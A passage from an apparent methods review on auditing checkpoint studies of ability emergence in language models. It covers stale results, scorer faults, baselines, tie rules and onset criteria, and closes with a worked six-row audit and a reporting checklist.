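About half of the associations were therefore in the memory, although the models couldn't retrieve them. Training may not have put them there, because the memory stores pairs by design. All 32 models in the comparison had been trained, and an untrained model might also have scored well above 5%. Testing one would show how much of the 52.3% was learned.

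The same experiments show how much a failure can depend on when training stops. With the usual learning-rate schedule, three of 16 models had learned the task by step 2,000. When the learning rate fell more slowly, 11 of 16 models with the same seeds had learned it by then. Many of the original failures were models that hadn't learned the task yet, so anyone who stopped evaluating at that step would have mistaken slow learning for inability.

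*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* used similar decoders on small models learning eight tasks, including copying, sorting and arithmetic. Just before the smallest model learned to copy five digits, its accuracy was 0%, but a decoder could recover 81% of the correct tokens. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the model had to get the whole answer right. If errors were independent, 81% per token would give 0.81^5 ≈ 35% for five tokens, which is still far above 0%.

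For two-digit addition, a difference in scoring could account for nearly all of the gap between the decoder's 75% and the model's 43%. The decoder was scored per token and the model on whole answers, which have two or three digits, and 0.75³ ≈ 42%.

### Tasks too easy to show an early internal change

The same study looked for a change inside the model that comes before an ability. It measured how many dimensions the model's internal states effectively use on each task:

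D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the states' spread that lies in direction i. If the spread divides evenly between two directions, D is 2. On every task, D dropped sharply within about the first 1,000 steps and then recovered.

For addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic (finding remainders), the low point nearly always came before the model reached 50% accuracy. Models learned the five easier tasks during or soon after the drop, so the study often found no measurable gap between the internal change and the ability. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model showed the same contrast, with no early signal on seven easy tests but a drop and recovery on a hard logic test roughly 49,000 steps before the model gained the ability.

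The result for hard tasks is weaker than it looks. If D always drops in the first 1,000 steps, any task that the model learns later will show a drop beforehand. The drop also occurred in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on the logic test, where accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%, which is a false alarm by Howe's standard.

Some of the easy onsets are doubtful too. The onset rule required at least 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row, but guessing scores 50% on the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With tests every 100 steps, a model making independent guesses would have about a 50% chance of a false onset in the first 1,000 steps. On the task of picking the larger of two numbers, always giving the same answer scores about 49% for two-digit numbers, and two of the models met the rule at step 100, the first test after training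 began. The evidence from copying, reversing and sorting is better, because guessing almost never produces a whole correct answer.

An onset can therefore be real even when no one sees an earlier internal change, since the model may have learned an easy task too quickly for the change to be seen first. To look for such a change, researchers need items that the model learns long after training starts, and several checkpoints from before that point. Testing several difficulty levels of one task makes this easier. The smallest model, for example, learned to add one-digit numbers at step 2,000, two-digit numbers at 5,700 and three-digit numbers at 7,500. Difficulty also depends on the model. The smallest model took 16,000 steps to learn the hardest remainder problems, while a model with 85 million parameters took 6,000.

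### Larger models

It is uncertain how far these findings extend to larger models and more complex abilities. Baherwani and colleagues used simple tasks and language models with fewer than a billion parameters. Howe's controlled runs covered one ability in models with at most two layers, and the memory experiments used one artificial task. In each case, the researchers knew what mechanism or information to look for. For an ability such as planning or writing software, nobody knows which internal pattern to copy into an earlier checkpoint.

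Researchers can block an ability in somewhat larger models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppressed copying throughout training in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters by leaving selected tokens out of the loss.

Compute is a greater obstacle for the largest models. *No Second Run* (2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch, which took three months. Such a run uses hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, so most projects can do only one at full length, which rules out both repeating it with several seeds and doing a full-length blocked run. The team instead gave intermediate checkpoints a small amount of fine-tuning. Scores after fine-tuning kept rising during periods when scores before fine-tuning seemed to have stalled. This method takes much less compute than a second pretraining run, but like the arithmetic experiments with correct rewards,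 it measures what a checkpoint can quickly learn as well as what it can already do.

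## How to audit the evaluation rows of a checkpoint study

If a score jumps at step 1,000, the model may have learned something, the scorer may have started accepting its answers, or a program may have copied a later result. To tell these apart, researchers need to go back to what the model wrote. The steps below are in order because the later ones use records from the earlier ones.

| Step | Faults it catches |
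|---|---|
| 1. Save raw outputs, continuous scores and checkpoint identities | Stale results, scorer errors, missing answers |
| 2. Check the training loss | Runs that never learned |
| 3. Test several starting models, or one base model repeatedly | Scores above chance before training |
| 4. Remove or shuffle the questions | Trivial items |
| 5. Check how the scorer handles ties | False gains and losses at early checkpoints |
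| 6. Sort the rows and inspect the frozen ones | Broken items and any remaining faults |
| 7. Apply a preset onset rule | Lucky passes, false dates |

Researchers apply the onset rule last but should write it down before they see any results.

### Saving the evidence

For every item at every checkpoint, the record should include the model's full output, the log-probability of each answer option, whether the model passed, the test settings and the scorer version. It should also include a hash of the weights file, because a file named "step-5000" may hold the wrong weights.

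If researchers save a model's outputs, they can fix a scorer without testing the model again. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) rescored answers to a set of questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The original scorer accepted only 8 or 9 of 96 answers, depending on the model. The corrected scorer accepted 87 to 91 of the same answers, mostly because it read decimal amounts properly. In a checkpoint study, the original scorer would have made most of these questions look too hard for the model.

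Two results that match too closely can also be a sign of an error. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested a method in which a model writes several answers and then picks one, but the analysis program scored the majority vote instead of the model's pick. The results looked normal, but the error came to light because the method's score matched the majority-vote score to the decimal place in all four settings, while the model's own picks were 8 to 17 points less accurate.

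Continuous scores can also reveal stale results. An item can pass at ten checkpoints in a row, but a log-probability such as −3.481927 will almost never repeat to the last digit after the weights change. If it repeats and the weight fingerprints differ, a program probably copied the earlier result. If the fingerprints match, the program tested the same weights twice.

Missing answers need their own entry in the record. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, the official scorer for the question-answering test ConditionalQA leaves questions with no answer out of the total. Suppose an early checkpoint gives readable answers to 20 of 100 questions and gets 12 right. It scores 12% on the whole test but 60% on the questions it answered, enough to meet a 50% threshold. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) lists six faults in its own scoring program, three of which were also wrong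 denominators.

### Runs that never learned

Training can fail without an error message. In *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment*, Truong, Kokate and Delorme (2026) trained networks to match two seconds of EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) to the part of a film the person was watching. Each training batch had 64 pairs, so guessing gives a loss of ln 64 ≈ 4.16. In about one run in ten, the loss stayed at that level from the start. The evaluation program still produced complete results for these runs, and their scores looked like those of networks trained on only a few people.

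Truong and colleagues identified a run as failed if its final training loss was more than 1.30 times the median for runs trained on the same number of people. They compared runs within these groups because the normal final loss rose from about 0.70 with ten people to about 2.8 with 1,863. The failed runs had 1.67 to 3.09 times their group's median loss, while the worst healthy run had 1.19 times, so any cutoff between 1.19 and 1.67 would have flagged the same runs. The team reran failed runs with new seeds but allowed at most three attempts, so that nobody could keep trying until they got a result they preferred. They also kept the files from the failed runs.

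This screen could miss some failures. The main experiment had three runs per group, and if two of them failed, the median would itself be a failed run's loss. With a failure rate of 10%, the probability of at least two failures in a group is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Over ten groups, the chance of this happening at least once is about 25%. Comparing each loss with 4.16 as well would catch those cases.

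A failed training run can leave every row flat, so researchers should check the loss curve when many unrelated rows never change. If the failed run is the only one at its model size, the abilities those rows test will seem to require a larger model.

Agreement between several scores from one run can't replace a second run. In an earlier experiment by Truong and colleagues, the largest group of people had only one run, and five scores all seemed to decline there. One of them, a correlation, fell by 0.035 from the next smaller group size to the largest, but it rose by 0.013 over the same step when there were three runs.

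### Measuring the starting score

In the EEG study, Truong and colleagues used their networks' output to predict features of the film, such as brightness and motion, and scored the predictions by correlation, where zero means no relation. Untrained networks with random weights reached 0.105, about a third of the best trained score of 0.306. They probably scored above zero because the team fitted a regression to each network's output, and even a random network passes on some information from the EEG. With fewer than about 50 people, no trained network reached 1.4 times the untrained score. Comparing those networks with zero would have made them look much more successful than they were.

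Testing the BabyLM models at step 0 exposed the false gain in object tracking, but one random starting model is not enough, because different seeds can produce models biased toward different answers. Testing more starting models takes little compute because they need no training. If researchers test 19 and set the threshold above the highest score, another random starting model has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it.

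A study of later training has only one base model, so researchers should test that model repeatedly and pool its answers, as in the pooled-baseline test for Qwen3-8B.

### Baselines that ignore the question

In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Mantha (2026) used a language model to turn each question and answer option into a vector (a list of numbers), then trained two small networks to pick the option closest to the question. The table shows what a system could score without this training.

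| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Picking the option that was most often right in the training data, without reading the question | 28.1% |
| Comparing the best language model's vectors, with no further training | 34.0% |
| Training the small networks on the same model's vectors | 46.0% |

Training therefore added 12 points to this model's starting score, while a comparison with guessing would suggest 21.

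Mantha also paired each question with another question's options, and accuracy fell to chance. A system that simply preferred common answers would have stayed above chance, so this is good evidence that the trained system used the question.

Researchers should repeat the test without the questions at every checkpoint, because the model may learn during training which options tend to be right. If the score rises just as much without the questions, the items are trivial. For agent tasks, researchers can run the same check with agents that do nothing or act at random.

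Test designers can also make guessing less likely to succeed. In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bundled several medical questions into one task and required every answer to be right. The chance of passing by guessing is 50% for one two-option question but 6.25% for a bundle of four. They also checked new tasks for shortcuts, ambiguity and trivially easy categories.

Bundling questions makes gradual learning look more abrupt in checkpoint studies, as exact match does with long answers. Researchers who bundle questions should also save the answer to each one.

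### Ties between answers

A tie occurs when two or more options share the highest score. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) found that an analysis program had counted ties as wins when calculating an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The faulty AUC was 0.597, above the chance level of 0.5. The corrected AUC, which counts each tie as half a win, was 0.467.

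If nothing else changed, these two numbers show how common ties were. With W for the share of wins and T for the share of ties,

W + T = 0.597 and W + T/2 = 0.467,

so T = 0.26 and W ≈ 0.34. The signal had more losses (40%) than wins, and the ties alone made it look better than chance.

For questions with several options, a fair rule gives each tied option an equal share of the credit:

credit = 1/m if the right answer is among the m options tied for the top score, and 0 otherwise.

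Mantha and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) both used this rule, which gives the average score that random tie-breaking would produce, without the added noise.

Other rules can give very different results. *ReactionBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict people's reactions to videos. In a preliminary comparison on 150 questions, models rated each option separately from 1 to 10, which produced many ties.

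| | GPT-5 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tie for the top | 52.0% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy, counting ties as wrong | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Accuracy, sharing the credit | 37.8% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy, leaving out tied questions | 41.7% | 62.0% |

The two models score nearly the same under either of the first two rules. Leaving out ties puts Qwen 20 points ahead, because Qwen then has 31 right answers out of 50 questions and GPT-5 has 30 out of 72.

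*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) calculated how much tie-breaking affects MMLU accuracy when models rate each option from 0 to 100. Depending on how ties are broken, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy could range from 59.6% to 78.3%.

Ties can create a false onset if they become rarer during training. Suppose an untrained model, run at low numerical precision, gives both options the same probability on 60% of two-option questions and guesses on the rest. By step 1,000 the ties have disappeared, but the model is still guessing.

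| Rule for ties | Score at step 0 | Score at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as right | 80% | 50% |
| Count as wrong | 20% | 50% |
| Share the credit | 50% | 50% |

Counting ties as wrong makes the score rise 30 points without any learning, and counting them as right makes it fall by 30. Choosing the first tied option in the file would also give 80% at step 0 if the right answer is always stored first.

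### Sorting the rows

Once the scoring is sound, researchers can sort rows by how their results change.

| Pattern | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Always passed | Ability already present, trivial item, scorer that accepts anything, stale result |
| Never passed | Item too hard, wrong answer key, scorer that rejects the format, failed training, stale result |
| Changed once | Real onset, change of answer format, trivial item, partly stale record |
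| Changed repeatedly | Guessing, sampling noise, real swings |

For rows that never change, it makes sense to start with the easiest check, which is using fingerprints and log-probabilities to see whether the result is stale. To test the scorer, researchers can give it the right answer in several reasonable formats, a wrong answer and an empty one. If it rejects any version of the right answer, or accepts the wrong or empty one, it is broken. Someone who knows the subject has to check the answer key, because a working scorer will still mark answers wrongly if the key is wrong.

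The loss curve then shows whether the run failed to train, and testing the item without its question shows whether it is trivial. A frozen row that passes all these checks may be a valid result. If the model never solves an item, testing a stronger model can show that the item is solvable.

Rows that changed once need the same checks. Researchers with enough resources can get stronger evidence from a training run in which the ability can't form. Rows that changed repeatedly need more samples or more checkpoints before anyone can tell when the ability appeared.

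### Setting the onset rule

A good rule requires a margin over the starting score. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked when two OLMo models learned individual facts in six question formats, such as open questions and multiple choice. They rescaled the probability p of the right answer as

(p − c) / (1 − c),

where c is the chance level for that format. They counted a fact as known when the average over ten wordings of the question exceeded 0.6. This means a probability above 0.60 for an open question, 0.70 with four options and 0.80 with two. They also moved the right answer through every position, so that always choosing the same position would give no advantage.

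Setting c to the measured starting score is safer than setting it to the chance level. In Mantha's study, an accuracy of 46.0% becomes 0.28 on this scale if c is the chance level of 25.0%, but 0.18 if c is the measured starting score of 34.0%.

The rule should also require the score to hold across several evaluations. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, trained small networks on invented facts and tested whether they could combine two relations to infer a third. In one experiment, a network had to answer every test question correctly at ten consecutive evaluations and also meet a limit on a continuous measure of error. A rule this strict works only if evaluations are frequent.

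If the starting model already meets the threshold, its onset is left-censored and belongs in the results without a date. In another of Rydel's experiments, each network received a new fact from which it could infer other answers, and Rydel measured how long the network took to reach 90% accuracy. One of the 200 simplest networks was already above 90% when it received the fact, so its time was zero. Rydel compared times on a logarithmic scale, and zero has no logarithm, so Rydel left this network out of that comparison but kept it in the other counts.

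Replacing zero with a small number would not solve this problem, because the average would depend on the number chosen. Suppose two skills appear at steps 100 and 10,000, and a third is present at the start. If the third counts as step 1, averaging on a log scale gives step 100. If it counts as step 0.001, the result is step 10. Omitting such cases makes little difference when they are one network in 200, but a fine-tuning study might have to omit most of its skills.

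A high starting score may not last. In a third experiment, Rydel's networks needed 72 right answers out of 80. Most started at zero, but one started at 63, just nine short. A copy of that network that never received the new fact later fell to zero.

Researchers should report an onset as an interval, from the last checkpoint that failed to the first that passed. Rydel did this when comparing predicted and observed times. The typical interval was between 58.5 and 943 epochs (passes through the training data) long, depending on the type of network.

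### A worked audit of six rows

In this constructed example, researchers fine-tune a model and test seven checkpoints on six skills, with 20 questions per skill. The price questions require a written number, and the others have four options. The table shows the number of correct answers, and the researchers date each skill's onset to the first checkpoint with at least ten.

| Skill | Step 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 | Onset |
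|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | 5 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 1,500 |
| Dates | 9 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 500 |
| Idioms | 4 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 1,000 |
| Prices | 0 | 0 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 1,000 |
| Translation | 5 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Riddles | 5 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1,000 |

Total accuracy rises from 28% at step 500 to 63% at step 1,000. The main claim is that fine-tuning produced all six skills, four of them suddenly at step 1,000.

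The audit identifies when a skill appears by a rule written before the tests. The onset is the first of three consecutive checkpoints that each get at least 12 answers right and score at least five higher than both the base model's average and their own score without the questions. If the base model averages 12 or more over ten tests, the skill was present at the start. If a skill improves no more with the questions than without them, it has no valid row.

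The saved records show two scoring problems. In the price row, the base model wrote answers such as "$12.50", but the scorer accepted only bare numbers. Rescoring the saved outputs gives 15, 16, 16, 17, 17, 16 and 17. In the translation row, the log-probabilities from step 1,000 onward are identical to the last digit because a program copied the final result into the earlier entries. Retesting those checkpoints gives 5, 6, 6, 8, 12, 14 and 15 for the whole row.

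The next table adds the baselines and gives the corrected onsets.

| Skill | Base model, average of ten tests | Step 3,000 without the questions | Finding | Corrected onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | 5.2 | 5 | Live | Between 1,000 and 1,500 |
| Dates | 12.6 | 5 | Unlucky first test | Present at the start |
| Idioms | 4.9 | 12 | Trivial: the right option is usually the longest | No valid row |
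| Prices | 15.4 | 0 | Scorer rejected dollar signs | Present at the start |
| Translation | 5.3 | 6 | Stale results | Between 1,500 and 2,000 |
| Riddles | 5.1 | 5 | One lucky score | None by step 3,000 |

The idiom score without the questions was also 12 at step 1,000, so the model had learned to pick the longest option by then. The corrected claim is that two of the five testable skills were present before fine-tuning, two appeared during it at different times, neither at step 1,000, and one never appeared.

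Without the idiom row, and using the base model's averages at step 0, total accuracy is now 44%, 45%, 55%, 58%, 64%, 68% and 70%. The largest rise between neighboring checkpoints is 10 points, down from 35, and the lucky riddle score accounts for six of those points. With the idiom row included, the largest rise is 14 points. Most of the original jump therefore came from the scorer and the copied results, whether or not the idioms are included.

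### Does removing rows create a new bias?

Checking only the rows that jump for faults can bias the result, even if every row removed is faulty. Someone who expects learning to be gradual might do this. Suppose 50 of 100 rows jump, and 20% of the rows in each half are faulty. Checking only the jumps removes ten rows and lowers the share of jumps from 50% to 44% (40 of 90). Checking every row removes 20 and leaves the share at 50% (40 of 80).

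The best protection is to write the exclusion rules in advance and apply them to every row. Whoever judges the questions and answer keys should not see the scores. Researchers should repair a row when they can so that it stays in the total, as the price and translation rows did in the example.

No one can foresee every fault, so studies should also report results with and without the excluded rows. Elhelo and colleagues give enough detail for readers to check the effect of their exclusions. They predicted that if a model stores each fact in one place, then once it knows a fact in one format and is competent in another, it should know the fact in both. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they had 1,380 pairs of a fact and a format, and left out 349 for these reasons:

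| Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The model learned the fact in this format first, so there was nothing to predict | 174 |
| The model was no longer competent in this format at the expected checkpoint | 113 |
| The model no longer knew the fact in any other format | 62 |

The prediction failed for 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs, or about 494. The last two reasons, which cover 175 pairs, applied only when the prediction had failed. Counting those pairs as failures gives

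(494 + 175) / (1,031 + 175) = 669 / 1,206 ≈ 55%.

Applying the same two reasons for exclusion to pairs where the prediction held would remove only successes, which would also raise the failure rate. The one-sided exclusions therefore worked against the paper's conclusion that models often fail to transfer facts between formats. Even if all 175 pairs counted as successes, the failure rate would be 41%.

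Elhelo and colleagues also tried onset thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 instead of 0.6. The failure rate stayed between 47.9% and 50.9% for the smaller model, but ranged from 33.5% to 50.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The lowest figure comes from the strictest threshold, which left about two-thirds as many pairs to test. The exact rate for the larger model is therefore less certain than the general finding.

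An audit that corrects a result should keep the original alongside it. İşcan first found that a method for choosing how a code model spends its attempts gained 6.0 percentage points over the best fixed choice. However, the method had used 12 attempts and the fixed choice had used eight. With eight each, the gain was 2.2 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.20). İşcan kept both results and marked the first as superseded, so readers can see what changed and why.

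### Reporting checklist

A checkpoint study that claims an ability emerged should report:

- the checkpoints tested, with fingerprints of their weights, and the number of training runs;
- the starting score, how many models or repeated tests it comes from, and the scores without the questions;
- how the scorer handles ties, missing answers and different answer formats;
- the onset rule, when the researchers wrote it, and the results under at least one other threshold;
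- the number of rows that always passed, never passed, changed once and changed repeatedly;
- each onset as an interval, with separate counts for skills present at the start and skills that never appeared;
- every excluded row and failed run, with the reason, and the main result both with and without the excluded rows;
- the raw outputs and scoring code, including any results that a correction replaced.
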